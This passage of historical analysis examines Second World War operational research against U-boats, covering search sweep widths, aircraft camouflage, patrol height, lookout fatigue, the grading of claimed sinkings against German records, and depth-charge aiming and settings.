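The effective sweep width is the width that would have made the expected number equal the actual number. Over the whole region it was 0.7 miles, about a seventh of the assumed width.

Within 400 miles of the bases, aircraft made 10 contacts out of 141 expected, and beyond that they made 16 out of 50. Poor lookouts or bad equipment might explain a general shortfall, but they don't easily explain why it was so much worse near the bases. Aircraft had to fly through the near zones to reach the far ones, so many of the same crews must have searched both. Luck isn't a good explanation for these figures either.

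Sternhell and Thorndike think the U-boats probably took fewer precautions far from shore. The expected figures counted all U-boats, including submerged ones that no crew could see, and U-boats near the bases spent much of their time submerged.

Radar results from Trinidad in October and November 1942 fit this explanation. Aircraft using radar made one contact in 600 hours by day and one in 50 hours by night, presumably because the U-boats surfaced after dark. There were only 13 contacts in all, but the difference is large.

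Better lookout training would not have helped much if the U-boats were submerged. The remedy was to fly farther out, or at night with radar. But aircraft patrolling farther out spent more of their endurance getting there, and the near patrols still had some value because they kept U-boats submerged.

Another comparison involved ships that had lost sonar contact with a U-boat after attacking it. Ships that resumed searching after an average of 22 minutes regained contact in 53 per cent of 19 cases, while those that resumed after an average of 90 minutes did so in 25 per cent of 12. Sternhell and Thorndike matched these results fairly well by assuming that each ship swept about five square miles an hour, half of what earlier sonar estimates implied. They suggest that the U-boats may have hidden under layers of water that deflect sound, that the explosions and wakes may have interfered with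 the sonar, or that the earlier estimates were too optimistic.

### Aircraft that could not find their convoys

Coastal Command's convoy escorts also fell short of plan. Walton puts their failure rate in meeting distant convoys in 1941 at nearly 80 per cent, higher than the Air Ministry's figures for late that year.

Many crews searched for convoys in the wrong place because the positions they had were inaccurate. Evasion, which U-boats practised, could not explain these failed searches, because a convoy was large, stayed on the surface and wanted to be found.

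Search theory shows how much extra flying such errors could require. To allow for up to twice the average error of 35 miles along the convoy's course and 15 miles across it, a crew would have to search an area of 140 by 60 miles, or 8,400 square miles. If they could see a convoy ten miles away on either side, the sweep width would be 20 miles, and a search with no gaps or overlaps would take 420 miles of flying. At 125 knots that would take more than three hours, for an aircraft already near the limit of its range.

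Walton credits the ORS with introducing better search patterns and encouraging crews to use navigational aids that they had neglected. Most of the uncertainty about a convoy's position lay along its course, so a search that stretched farther along the course than across it would have suited the problem. But no search pattern could help crews as much as the radio bearings they later got from the convoys.

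### Where the theory fails

The number of sightings depends on the U-boat density multiplied by the sweep width, so sightings alone cannot show which of the two estimates is wrong. If intelligence had put twice as many U-boats off Morocco as were there, the true effective sweep width would have been 1.4 miles, not 0.7. If it had overestimated the number near the coast in particular, that could have produced part of the pattern that Sternhell and Thorndike attribute to the U-boats' caution. ASWORG's carrier report calls the US Navy's daily estimates of U-boat positions very reliable for finding concentrations, but counting the boats in a concentration is harder than finding it.

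The sweep width also changes during a patrol. The carrier report judged that an observer's efficiency dropped rapidly after two and a half to three hours. Morse writes that fatigue could halve a radar operator's detection range.

Rescue services adopted the theory after the war and kept its simplifications for decades. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) explains that the standard planning method, then about 50 years old, treated the inverse-cube law as accurate enough in all search conditions. By 1996, nobody could find a record of why its designers had assumed this.

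Unlike people adrift in a lifeboat, U-boat crews tried to avoid being found. They could dive when lookouts saw an aircraft, change their habits, or fit new equipment. Sternhell and Thorndike report that, by most estimates, the schnorchel cut aircraft sweep widths to between a tenth and a hundredth of their value against a surfaced boat. A sweep width measured in one month might therefore be badly wrong a few months later. In 1974, Morse still described the theory of searching for an evading target as only just beginning.

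Commanders could sometimes use a U-boat's reactions to aircraft against it. After it dived, aircraft could patrol the whole area it might have reached, often enough to keep it submerged until its batteries or crew gave out. Or they could stay away from where it had dived and patrol a box around that point, so that the boat would surface and run into them. Sternhell and Thorndike calculate that patrolling from 1 to 36 hours after contact takes 1,050 flying hours with the first method and 150 with the second.

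Sternhell and Thorndike examined 18 hunts in American waters in 1943, though they warn that this is too few to rely on. Aircraft regained contact in nine of the 12 hunts that used the box method, with an average of 75 flying hours in the hunt area. They regained it in only one of the four that tried to exhaust the U-boat, with an average of 300 hours.

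## Aircraft camouflage, patrol height and lookout practice

If a U-boat's lookouts saw an aircraft before the aircrew saw the boat, the boat could dive, and the patrol might pass over it without recording anything. The sweep width of a visual patrol therefore depended on how well both sides kept watch.

A crew that saw the U-boat still had little time to attack. At 125 knots an aircraft covers a mile in about half a minute. If the U-boat also needs half a minute to submerge, the aircraft must get within a mile unnoticed to arrive before it disappears. Coastal Command called an attack "Class A" if the U-boat was still visible or had submerged less than 15 seconds earlier, since attacks on boats that had been down longer rarely succeeded. Even for a Class A attack, the aircraft had to get within about a mile and a half unnoticed.

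The ORS examined all U-boat sightings up to May 1941 to see what each boat was doing when the aircrew first saw it. Nearly 40 per cent were already diving, and another 20 per cent were showing only a periscope. The Air Ministry concludes from this that at least 60 per cent of the boats had seen the aircraft first. A few of those at periscope depth may have been there for another reason, such as stalking a ship, but a boat that was diving had almost certainly seen something.

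### The boats that crews never saw

The sighting reports could not include U-boats that dived before aircrews could see them. Blackett had already estimated how many there were in April 1941, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Paint it White*, which draws on Stephen Budiansky's book *Blackett's War*. He was visiting the Liverpool headquarters that directed the convoy escorts, where a wall map showed the estimated positions of all U-boats in the Atlantic. On the back of an envelope he compared expected with actual sightings and found that crews should have seen four times as many boats as they had reported. Sternhell and Thorndike later made the same kind of comparison for the patrols off Morocco.

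Either the U-boats were cruising submerged, or they were cruising on the surface and diving before the aircraft saw them. Prisoners said that U-boats seldom submerged unless they had sighted an aircraft, so Blackett thought the second explanation was probably right. He estimated that about four in five dived unseen, though a factor of four strictly gives three in four.

Combining the factor of four with the ORS's sightings gives a rough picture of what happened to every 100 U-boats that a patrol should have seen:

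| | U-boats |
|---|---|
| Dived before the crew saw them | 75 |
| Already diving when sighted | 10 |
| Showing only a periscope when sighted | 5 |
| On the surface and not diving | 10 |

On these figures, about 90 boats in 100 saw the aircraft first.

The prisoners' evidence is the weak point. According to the Air Ministry, U-boats in 1941 stayed submerged as much as possible in daylight and surfaced at night. If many of the missing 75 were under water before any aircraft came near, no change to Coastal Command's aircraft would have helped crews see them. The positions on the wall map were also estimates.

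The ORS had some independent evidence from the weather. Nearly 30 per cent of the U-boats that were still visible when attacked had been caught in visibility of less than two miles, far more than the frequency of such weather would explain. Mist hindered the U-boats' lookouts more than it hindered the aircraft, which suggests that the crews relied mainly on sight for warning. Some boats also failed to dive in good visibility, so their lookouts were far from perfect.

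The ORS concluded that helping aircrews see farther in clear weather would produce more sightings but only slightly more attacks. To get many more attacks, the Command also had to make its aircraft harder for U-boat lookouts to spot.

### From black to white

Many of the aircraft were black because they were night bombers transferred from Bomber Command, which painted them to reflect as little light from searchlights as possible. By day, a U-boat's lookouts saw them as dark shapes against a bright sky.

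The idea of changing the colour came from outside the ORS. According to Hansard's *HC Deb 24 April 1940 vol 360 c183* (1940), the MP Geoffrey Mander asked in April 1940 whether Coastal Command's aircraft would get camouflage better suited to flying over water. The minister replied that the flying boats already had it, but that landplanes also needed camouflage while on their airfields. In the spring of 1941 one of the Command's groups asked permission to paint the undersides of its Wellingtons and Whitleys light blue. In Budiansky's version, an RAF wing commander asked Blackett what colour the aircraft were. The ORS encouraged the experiments and worked on the scheme that followed.

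White paint could do little to hide the underside of an aircraft under an overcast sky, because the only light reaching it comes up from the sea, at about a twentieth of the brightness of the sky. Even a perfectly white underside would look about 95 per cent darker than the cloud behind it, and a black one only slightly darker. A vertical side faces half the sky, so white paint could make it up to half as bright as the background. Much of the benefit presumably came from the sides and the front edges of the wings, which a lookout would see when the aircraft was still far away and low on the horizon.

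The ORS also considered putting lamps under the aircraft to brighten it further. Lancaster University's *Aircraft Camouflage* reports that the aircraft could not supply enough power for them.

The first experimental white undersides appeared in September 1941, and by the end of the year the Command had settled on a scheme. Aircraft on normal patrols had white undersides and sides. Those in the Mediterranean and other places with strong sunlight had dark grey sides. Aircraft likely to meet searchlights stayed black.

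### How much the paint gained

Accounts of the trials all give a figure of about 20 per cent but disagree about what it measures. Smithsonian magazine says that white paint cut the average maximum distance at which an observer could see the aircraft by a fifth. Lancaster University says that a white aircraft could get about 20 per cent closer to a U-boat undetected, and that white aircraft sighted 40 per cent more U-boats before they submerged than black ones did. Walton says that the paint raised the rate at which crews detected surfaced U-boats by 20 per cent.

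Walton cites Waddington's history for his 20 per cent figure. Lancaster University's pages on visual problems roughly follow a chapter of the same book, according to its *Acknowledgements*, so both probably describe the same trials. The figure is more likely to be a distance, as Budiansky also reports, and Walton seems to have turned it into a detection rate. Lancaster University warns that the test conditions were very poor.

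Williams predicted that the change would increase sightings and sinkings by 30 per cent. Shortening the distance at which lookouts notice an aircraft by a fifth could plausibly have that effect. For example, if an aircraft's crew always sees a surfaced U-boat at four miles, and the boat's lookouts are equally likely to first notice a black aircraft at any distance up to ten miles, the crew sees the boat first 40 per cent of the time. If white paint reduces the lookouts' limit to eight miles, that rises to 50 per cent, a gain of a quarter. The gain is larger if lookouts seldom let an aircraft get very close.

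The same invented figures also show why the ORS wanted to do more than improve the aircrews' eyesight:

| | U-boats sighted before they see the aircraft | U-boats that let the aircraft within 1½ miles |
|---|---|---|
| Black aircraft, crew sees four miles | 40% | 15% |
| Black aircraft, crew sees five miles | 50% | 15% |
| White aircraft, crew sees four miles | 50% | 19% |

Spotting U-boats from farther away and camouflaging the aircraft increase sightings equally, but only camouflage lets more aircraft get close enough for a Class A attack.

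### What happened afterwards

In the winter before the camouflage changed, patrols made one sighting for every 700 hours of flying. By the summer of 1941, with the new camouflage "and other improvements", they made one for every 350, according to Smithsonian magazine. Lancaster University's *OR against the U-boat* repeats an estimate that painting the day bombers white doubled sightings.

The white undersides were still an experiment in September 1941, so they can have had little effect on results that summer. The number of U-boats at sea in the Atlantic also doubled between April and August, which by itself would halve the flying hours needed for each sighting if the boats were spread over the same area. Better weather and longer days would have helped too.

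According to Lancaster University's *Analysis of Decisions*, a review in the spring of 1944 found that the share of U-boats that submerged before an aircraft sighted them had fallen from 66 per cent to between 10 and 35 per cent, depending on visibility. The fall was credited to the camouflage and better lookouts, though the review acknowledged that U-boat crews were less well trained by then.

A change in U-boat tactics may have been at least as important. Walton writes that from April 1943 U-boats began staying on the surface to fight aircraft with their guns. In these figures, a boat whose crew saw the aircraft and chose to shoot at it would look much like one whose lookouts had failed. Centimetre radar, which came into service that spring, also let aircrews find boats from farther away.

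None of these accounts compares black and white aircraft flying the same patrols in the same months, so the trials remain the best evidence of the paint's effect. They suggest a gain of perhaps 30 or 40 per cent for the cost of some paint, but the wartime records do not isolate that effect well enough to confirm or refute it.

### Patrol height

A crew could also change how high it flew. In *Offensive Search*, Sternhell and Thorndike calculate that an aircraft in 15-mile visibility has a sweep width of 8 miles at 500 feet, 10 at 1,000 feet, 12 at 5,000 and 14 at 10,000. In three-mile visibility, climbing from 500 to 2,000 feet adds only half a mile. They then give the sightings from every 100 sorties over the Bay of Biscay in May 1943:

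| Visibility | Below 2,000 feet | Above 2,000 feet | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 miles | 6.2 | 7.9 | 27% |
| 5–12 miles | 14 | 26 | 86% |
| Over 12 miles | 22 | 37 | 68% |

Height helped most in good visibility, as the theory predicts, but the gain was larger than predicted. Going from 1,000 to 5,000 feet should widen the sweep by only a fifth. Some of the extra gain may come from differences between aircraft, because heights were not assigned at random. If aircraft with better radar or longer endurance tended to fly higher, they would have made more sightings per sortie anyway. U-boat lookouts may also have missed high aircraft more often, which the calculated sweep widths do not take into account.

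The obvious objection to flying high was that the crew had to come down again to drop its depth charges, and might give the U-boat time to dive. Coastal Command's sightings from June to November 1943 do not show this:

| Patrol height | Sightings | Class A attacks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2,000 feet | 96 | 44 | 46% |
| 2,000–4,000 feet | 86 | 34 | 40% |
| Above 4,000 feet | 38 | 18 | 47% |

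Sternhell and Thorndike print 41 per cent in the last row, which does not match their counts, but the figure calculated from those counts leads to the same conclusion. They suggest that U-boat lookouts tended to scan the horizon for aircraft, so that a crew approaching from higher up had a better chance of arriving unseen.

The results of American attacks in the second half of 1942 were similar. Aircraft patrolling below 2,000 feet damaged or sank the U-boat in 10 of 91 attacks, and those above 2,000 feet did so in 6 of 68.

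These numbers are too small to rule out a moderate fall in the share of Class A attacks, but only a large fall would cancel the gain in sightings from flying higher. In visibility of 5 to 12 miles, 100 low sorties made 14 sightings, which at 46 per cent would yield about six Class A attacks. The 26 sightings from 100 high sorties would yield as many even if the share fell to 25 per cent.

### Height and radar

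The Command's policy for radar patrols was at first to fly as high as possible. Trials had suggested that radar's maximum range against a submarine grew with the square root of the aircraft's height, up to about 10,000 feet. Some squadrons disagreed because they found that at 5,000 feet the sea returns (echoes from the waves, which fill the middle of the radar screen) spread far enough to hide any U-boat within range.

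The ORS checked the theory against operational results and found that the squadrons had a point. Above 500 to 1,000 feet the pick-up range grew much more slowly than the square root of the height, while the sea returns did grow at about that rate. An operator could see a U-boat only while it was inside the pick-up range and outside the sea returns, so the best height was the one with the widest gap between them. Invented figures, in miles, show how this works:

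| Height (feet) | Pick-up range | Sea returns, moderate sea | Gap | Sea returns, rough sea | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 9.5 | 2.8 | **6.7** | 4.2 | **5.3** |
| 2,000 | 11.0 | 4.0 | **7.0** | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 4,000 | 12.0 | 5.7 | 6.3 | 8.5 | 3.5 |

In this example the best height is 2,000 feet in a moderate sea and 1,000 feet in a rough one. For the metre-wave radar of the time, the ORS found little or no gain from flying above 2,000 feet, and the best height was lower in rough seas or with a poor set. The radar laboratory and the Command's signals staff argued with the ORS about this until the autumn of 1942, when U-boats began to carry search receivers that could detect the radar. For later radars, the Command based its choice of height on operational results.

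The square-root rule had already affected another ORS study, an early 1942 comparison of squadrons' average pick-up ranges, in which the section used the rule to adjust each range to a height of 1,000 feet. No. 502 Squadron, which took part in the planned-flying trial, did considerably worse than the rest, and within six weeks the Command had withdrawn it to be re-equipped. The adjustment would have made any squadron that patrolled high look worse than it was, but that may not have been enough to explain No. 502's result, since the gap was large.

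### Lookouts

One member of the ORS worked full-time on improving lookouts. He visited stations and lectured crews on how to scan the sea regularly and what to look for. He also pressed headquarters for clear panels in the windows, windscreen wipers and better places to sit.

Binoculars lengthened sighting ranges by about 45 per cent, according to Lancaster University's *Improving Sighting Efficiency*, but crews complained that they were heavy and tired the eyes. A holder was invented to take the weight, and some squadrons adopted binoculars, but they produced only about 8 per cent of sightings. Crews mostly used them to examine something they had already spotted. Binoculars show only a small patch of sea at a time, so a lookout searching with them takes much longer to cover his sector.

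Coastal Command's tactical instruction put this work into practice by requiring a captain to keep at least two lookouts on watch, covering everything from straight ahead to 90 degrees on either side. One of them had to have binoculars. They were to search far enough out to have a good chance of seeing a U-boat before its crew saw the aircraft, and to change over every half hour whenever possible.

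### Radar operators and Mackworth's clock

Radar operators had to notice a small blip on a screen, often after hours of seeing nothing, and some missed blips. The ORS found that aircraft with large crews picked up more targets than those with small crews, presumably because they had more men to share the watch.

Walton writes that the bottom 15 per cent of radar training classes never detected a U-boat, and that the ORS therefore introduced tests to remove weak candidates during training. This is weaker evidence of poor skill if few men were involved, because contacts were so rare that many competent operators must have had none. If the whole group would have made three contacts at the average rate, it had a 5 per cent chance of making none by luck. If it would have made 20, that chance was negligible.

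Early in 1944 the ORS studied whether operators became less alert during a watch. Because fewer watches lasted into the later stages, it compared the contacts made at each stage with the number of watches still in progress. For example, if 1,000 watches produced 30 contacts in their first half-hour and 400 of them continued into a third, operators who stayed equally alert should have made 12 contacts in that third half-hour. Fewer than 12 would suggest that operators were becoming less alert.

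Lookout efficiency peaked after about 15 minutes on watch, then fell quickly, and was low after about 40 minutes. Tiredness may not account for all of the fall, because long watches were probably more common in small crews, which found fewer targets anyway.

A laboratory could avoid this problem by having everyone keep the same watch. At Cambridge, the psychologist Norman Mackworth was studying how long an airborne radar operator's shift should be. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the "Clock Test" that Mackworth built, in which people watched a six-inch pointer move round a blank dial in small, equal jumps and reported the occasional jump of double length. The task was easy but lasted two hours.

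Observers' accuracy fell by about 10 per cent after half an hour, then declined more slowly for the rest of the session. They did better with shorter spells, rest breaks or feedback on their performance. Amphetamines also helped for a time.

The laboratory figures are a poor guide to how many U-boats radar operators missed, because the clock gave its observers a signal every few minutes, while an operator might fly for months without seeing a U-boat. But the clock test and the flying records had different weaknesses, and both showed a marked decline within the first 40 minutes or so.

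The Cambridge scientists and the ORS both recommended limiting radar watches to half an hour. Coastal Command accepted their evidence but had crews change operators every 45 minutes. This was still a large improvement on the previous average of well over an hour. A third of a one-hour watch falls after the 40-minute mark, compared with a ninth of a 45-minute watch.

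## How U-boat sinkings were assessed

To learn which ways of attacking worked, the scientists had to know which attacks had sunk a U-boat. Usually nobody could see that, because a boat that was escaping disappeared under water just as a sinking one did. Oil, air bubbles and wreckage might come from a wreck or from a damaged boat that would still get home. Coastal Command told crews who saw these signs to stay over the spot in case the boat had to come up again. Early in the war the British declared U-29 sunk, but it returned home safely, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Escort Convoy Still Only Way*.

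Ships often could not be sure that they had attacked a submarine. *Attacks by Surface Craft*, a chapter of Sternhell and Thorndike's 1946 report, gives the results of 1,518 American practice attacks on friendly submarines. In 370 of them, about a quarter, the ship attacked something else, though a submarine was close by. Sonar also returned echoes from wakes, the sea floor and water disturbed by earlier explosions.

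### The committee and its grades

In Britain a committee in the Admiralty's Anti-U-boat Division used the written reports to grade each attack from A to I. McCartney (2020), in *The Archaeology of Second World War U-boat Losses in the English Channel*, describes its members as staff-trained officers who worked through the cases in batches, using standard forms. The American committees used almost the same scale, and their analysts combined the grades into four groups.

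| Grade | Admiralty's verdict | American analysts' group |
|---|---|---|
| A | Known sunk | Sunk |
| B | Probably sunk | Sunk |
| C | Probably damaged, possibly sunk | Damaged |
| D | Probably damaged, enough to send the boat home | Damaged |
| E | Probably slightly damaged | Damaged |
| F | Insufficient evidence of damage | Undamaged |
| G | U-boat present, no damage | Undamaged |
| H | Insufficient evidence that a U-boat was present | Non-submarine |
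| I | Target not a submarine | Non-submarine |

The Americans added a grade J for attacks with too little evidence to judge, and their analysts also put these attacks in the last group. They counted all the attacks on one submarine during a more or less continuous engagement as a single incident.

The committee graded an attack A only on conclusive evidence, such as survivors. It gave a B when it believed the attack had sunk the boat but could not prove it, and a C when the attack was promising but the evidence was weaker.

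Photographs sometimes proved that a U-boat had sunk. The U-boat Archive, a website of wartime records, has a sequence of photographs from the attack on U 524 that shows the bow rising as the boat sinks stern first, and survivors clinging to a floating cylinder. Survivors were good evidence even when they had seen little. In January 1943 the British submarine P.212 torpedoed a U-boat and picked up one man, who had been unconscious until his rescue. According to the U-boat Archive, naval intelligence matched his story to P.212's report to identify the boat as U 301.

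Coastal Command tried to stop crews from claiming too much. *Coastal Command Tactical Instruction 41*, of June 1943, forbade them to signal that they had destroyed a U-boat unless they were completely certain. An intelligence officer questioned them when they landed. Once they had rested, usually within a day, the squadron commander or his deputy went through the attack with them again and completed a longer report. The Command accepted that the second account might differ considerably from the first.

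Ships' reports had similar weaknesses. *Attacks by Surface Craft* warns that crews recorded ranges, bearings and times under the pressure of battle or later from memory, if they recorded them at all.

Most attacks were graded well below B. The Royal Australian Navy (1944) circulated a table of 276 attacks from January to March 1943, which lists 27 U-boats as sunk or probably sunk, 49 as damaged and 200 as having escaped undamaged.

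### What intercepted signals added

When the Allies could read German radio messages, the assessors had evidence that did not depend on the attacking crew. An order might show which boat was heading for the place where a ship had made an attack, and any later message from that boat would prove that it had survived.

According to McCartney, only one member of the Admiralty's committee had access to the signals of the Operational Intelligence Centre, which tracked U-boats. Russell (1980) describes in *Ultra, and the Campaign Against the U-Boats in World War II* how decoded messages in Washington went by a separate secure teleprinter to the headquarters of the US fleet, where only a handful of people knew the messages existed. A secure link connected the British and American rooms that plotted U-boat positions.

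The committee's verdicts could rest partly on evidence that the crews and other readers of the attack reports did not have. In the case of U212, for example, the committee had only enough evidence for a B, but it could name the boat because the Centre had followed it into its operating area.

### The verdicts and the German records

After the First World War, the Allies found that they had sunk rather fewer U-boats than their assessors had thought, so in the Second they asked for stronger evidence. The German surrender gave them a list of lost boats to compare with their own. *Agreement Between Allied Assessments of Attacks on U-Boats and the Results Revealed*, an appendix to the 1946 report, sets out the comparison:

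| Period | A | B | A and B | German list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 1939 – June 1940 | 24 | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| July 1940 – March 1941 | 13 | 7 | 20 | 13 |
| April – Dec 1941 | 26 | 1 | 27 | 27 |
| Jan – Sept 1942 | 27 | 23 | 50 | 50 |
| Oct 1942 – June 1943 | 79 | 49 | 128 | 144 |
| July 1943 – May 1944 | 117 | 79 | 196 | 206 |
| June 1944 – May 1945 | 105 | 54 | 159 | 179 |
| Total | 391 | 213 | 604 | 643 |

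Overall, the assessors undercounted by 39 boats, or about 6 per cent. Some of the uncounted boats had hit mines or had accidents that no Allied crew witnessed. The assessors overcounted only between July 1940 and March 1941, when they gave seven B verdicts that nobody has confirmed.

Both lists were incomplete for the last months of the war. *Summary of Antisubmarine Warfare World War II*, another chapter of the report, lists 733 German boats sunk, based on fuller records. Most of the additional losses were in the final year.

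The Allies counted 79 Italian submarines lost, against an actual total of 80, and 100 Japanese submarines lost, against an actual total of 123. Italian crews tended to surface and surrender, while Japanese crews seldom did, and Allied ships in the Pacific had less time to stay and look for evidence.

Before 1942 the assessors seldom used a B, but from January 1942 about two in five of the sinkings they counted were Bs. Codebreakers could not read the German naval code for most of that year, which may have contributed. But the share stayed nearly as high after they began reading it again in December, so this cannot be the whole explanation. By then aircraft were also sinking many more U-boats, and they could not usually stay at the scene of an attack for hours as a ship could.

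The totals were more accurate than the individual assessments. Some boats graded B had escaped and some with lower grades had sunk, so the errors partly cancelled out. According to the appendix, the combined count was good enough for practical purposes, but any single B was questionable.

### Evidence from the wrecks

McCartney tested the verdicts more directly for the last year of the war by diving on the U-boat wrecks in the English Channel. The Admiralty's 1946 list places 28 sinkings there between June 1944 and May 1945. He now counts 33, of which 20 match the list. Ten wrecks correspond to no sinking on it, and the other three lie where the Admiralty recorded a sinking but are probably different boats.

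He finds that the Admiralty had the right boat in the right place in 20 of the 35 sinkings that were either on the list or confirmed by a wreck on the seabed. It was right in 13 of 16 cases in the first phase of the campaign, which lasted until September 1944, but in only 7 of 19 after that, when the U-boats used their radios much less. The drop in signals intelligence was probably the main reason for the difference, though the division was also short of time by the end and closed before it could finish its analysis.

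The letter grades were a good guide to which assessments were correct. According to McCartney's table, the Admiralty was right about 17 of the 19 boats graded A and 3 of the 15 graded B. (His 19 include a boat that struck a rock, which the committee did not grade.) He has found no case in which the committee gave an A to an attack that sank nothing, although it sometimes named the wrong boat.

U325 shows how hard it could be to correct a verdict. The Admiralty first credited an attack in the Irish Sea with sinking it. Later investigators realised that debris from that attack had belonged to a man from U246, and that an overlooked signal had ordered U325 to the Channel. They concluded that U246, previously listed as lost in the Channel, had been lost in the Irish Sea. Official historians then suggested that a wreck off north Cornwall was U325. Axel Niestlé, a historian who has revised many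 of the wartime verdicts, disagreed and thought U325 could have been lost anywhere after its last message. Between 1945 and 2014 assessors put U325 in six different places, and its fate remains unproven.

Divers identified U480 by its rare rubber coating, at a different place from the one on the Admiralty's list. It had struck a mine.

These corrections also change which weapons are credited with sinkings. The 1946 list attributes one Channel sinking to mines, whereas McCartney attributes six. Nobody had witnessed the other five, and the assessors had tended to match missing boats to known attacks. He finds no Channel sinking in which aircraft alone had detected the boat. He also reattributes several sinkings from the hedgehog, which threw small contact-fuzed bombs ahead of a ship, to ordinary depth charges. The hedgehog's explosions gave clearer evidence of a hit, which may have made assessors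 more willing to credit it with sinkings.

### Photographs and aiming errors

Aircrews could not easily judge their own aim. A depth charge released at 50 feet exploded about five seconds later, three seconds after entering the water, when an aircraft flying at 125 knots was about 200 yards past it. Many aircraft therefore carried a camera with a mirror that photographed the sea behind them. Coastal Command instructed crews to start the camera at least five seconds before releasing the charges and to fly straight for 15 seconds afterwards.

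British analysts used photographs to measure the errors in 43 daylight attacks on visible U-boats between March and October 1943. The crews aimed by eye in all of them. According to *Attacks by Aircraft*, the mean error was 141 feet along the aircraft's course and 71 feet to the side. On average the charges landed 86 feet too far forward. Each charge could sink a U-boat only within about 19 feet, but crews dropped several in a line, called a stick, to allow for error.

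The photographs were not a fair sample of all attacks. When an aircraft flew along the U-boat's track and its aim was good, the explosions hid the boat and spoiled the picture. The sideways error estimated from the photographs for attacks along the track is therefore somewhat too large.

A U-boat moves forward while the charges fall and sink, so crews had learned to aim ahead of it. At a diving speed of 6 knots, it covers about 50 feet in five seconds. Lancaster University reports that photographs showed crews aiming too far ahead, with their charges landing on average about 60 yards in front of the conning tower. The Command then told them to aim at the conning tower.

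The June 1943 instruction contains both rules. By its calculation, the centre of the stick should be 50 feet ahead of the conning tower, but the tower is the preferred aiming point if the crew can still see it, even though the stick would then in theory fall 50 feet behind.

That instruction came out halfway through the period of the 43 photographs, so earlier photographs probably prompted it, and the complete analysis cannot have. This may also explain why the error Lancaster University gives is so much larger, and why the later analysis found no systematic mistake in allowing for the U-boat's movement. The 86 feet in the later analysis is an overshoot along the aircraft's course, which in an attack from the side does not depend on how far the U-boat had moved.

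Lancaster University says the new aiming point is thought to have increased sinkings by 50 per cent. Correcting the 86-foot overshoot would not be enough to do that. *Attacks by Aircraft* describes a stick of four charges that covers 160 feet along the aircraft's course in an attack from the side. If the errors were normally distributed, with the mean error and overshoot from the photographs, the U-boat would be within those 160 feet about 35 per cent of the time. This would rise to about 40 per cent with the same scatter but no overshoot, a gain of about a seventh. Correcting an error of 60 yards would gain much more, so the 50 per cent is plausible if the earlier photographs were typical.

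A new low-level bombsight, the Mark III, came into wide use in mid-1943. It reduced the average range error from 180 feet to 130 and the sideways error from 56 feet to 33. The bomb aimer now chose the moment of release, so the pilot could concentrate on flying straight over the target. Sinkings rose by about 35 per cent, but there were only 32 attacks, so the increase was a few U-boats at most.

### Working with uncertain counts

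Analysts could seldom compare tactics by counting sinkings alone, because there were so few. Of the 167 independent attacks American aircraft made in the Atlantic and Mediterranean between July and December 1942, only about eight were graded A or B, and about 19 were graded A to D. Counting all four grades as successes, attacks from July 1942 to July 1943 succeeded 13 per cent of the time with one to three depth bombs, 21 per cent with four, and 34 per cent with five or more.

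Counting damaged U-boats as well as sunk ones assumes that whatever improves the chance of damaging a U-boat also improves the chance of sinking it. That seems reasonable when the change is to drop more bombs. It would be less reliable for comparing a depth charge, which could damage a U-boat without sinking it, with a contact bomb, which did nothing unless it hit.

When calculating success rates, analysts usually left out attacks graded H, I or J, although *Attacks by Surface Craft* says a submarine was probably present in a considerable number of the H cases. Those attacks had mostly failed, so leaving them out makes the success rate look higher. For example, if 100 attacks sink ten U-boats and 30 of the attacks are graded H, leaving out those 30 gives a success rate of 14 per cent. If half of the 30 were attacks on real U-boats that escaped, the true rate is 12 per cent.

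Measuring accuracy avoided some of these problems, because every attack with a usable photograph gave a result, whether or not the U-boat sank. Coastal Command classed attacks between May and December 1943 as good, moderate or bad, and compared them with how much the bomb aimer had practised in the month before. Bomb aimers who had dropped more than ten practice bombs made good attacks 65 per cent of the time and bad ones 15 per cent. For those who had dropped fewer than ten, the figures were 51 and 36 per cent. Some of the difference may have arisen because better squadrons practised more.

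## The shallow depth-charge setting

At the start of the war, the depth charges that aircraft dropped on U-boats usually exploded 100 or 150 feet down. Lancaster University's *Choosing the Depth* explains that planners chose these depths by estimating how long a U-boat had between sighting an aircraft and the explosion, and how deep it could dive in that time.

If lookouts see an aircraft four miles away, they have about two minutes before it arrives. If the U-boat takes half a minute to submerge and then descends at a foot a second, it will be roughly 100 feet deep when the charges fall, so a 100-foot setting would be about right.

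But the aircraft's crew would not know where the boat was. *Attacks by Aircraft*, a chapter in Sternhell and Thorndike's 1946 report, estimates that a 500-ton U-boat could be anywhere in an area of 270,000 square feet one minute after it disappeared. A stick of four charges covered about 30,000 square feet, so even at exactly the right depth it had about one chance in nine. After two minutes the chance was much smaller.

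Williams made this objection in his 1941 report on air attacks. According to the historian Colin Baxter, Williams studied 215 attacks up to May 1941. About 1 per cent had definitely sunk the U-boat, 2½ per cent had probably sunk it, and 15 per cent had done some damage. In about 40 per cent of the attacks, the U-boat was still visible or had been out of sight for less than 15 seconds. Williams estimated that such a boat was potentially about ten times as good a target as one that had been out of sight for longer.

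A good target was worth ten poor ones, so the 40 good targets in every 100 attacks accounted for about 87 per cent of the sinkings Coastal Command could hope for. It therefore had little to lose by choosing a setting that suited only those targets.

A depth charge set to explode at 100 feet was too deep to sink a surfaced U-boat. The boat's pressure hull reached about 14 feet below the water, so even a charge directly underneath exploded more than 80 feet away, and the lethal radius was only 15 to 20 feet. The setting suited only boats submerged to around that depth, which crews could not locate.

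### The lethal area of a stick

*Attacks by Aircraft* shows how to calculate the chance of sinking a U-boat near the surface. Its example uses American depth bombs with 250 pounds of TNT and a lethal radius of 17½ feet, which explode 30 feet down. The centre of the U-boat's hull may be at any depth from 6½ feet, when the boat is on the surface, to 40 feet, when it has been down for 15 seconds.

Averaged over those depths, a bomb sinks the boat if it explodes within about 20 feet of the hull's centre line and no more than 95 feet ahead of or behind the middle of the boat. Each bomb therefore has a lethal area of 40 by 190 feet.

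An aircraft attacking from the side drops four bombs 40 feet apart. Their lethal areas just touch, and together they cover 160 feet along the aircraft's course and 190 feet across it. The attack succeeds if the centre of the U-boat is inside this rectangle.

Half of all sticks land within 120 feet of the target along the aircraft's course, and half land within 65 feet of it to the side. If the errors follow a normal distribution centred on the U-boat, the chances are:

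**Within 80 feet along the course: 0.35**

**Within 95 feet to the side: 0.68**

**Both: 0.35 × 0.68 = 0.24**

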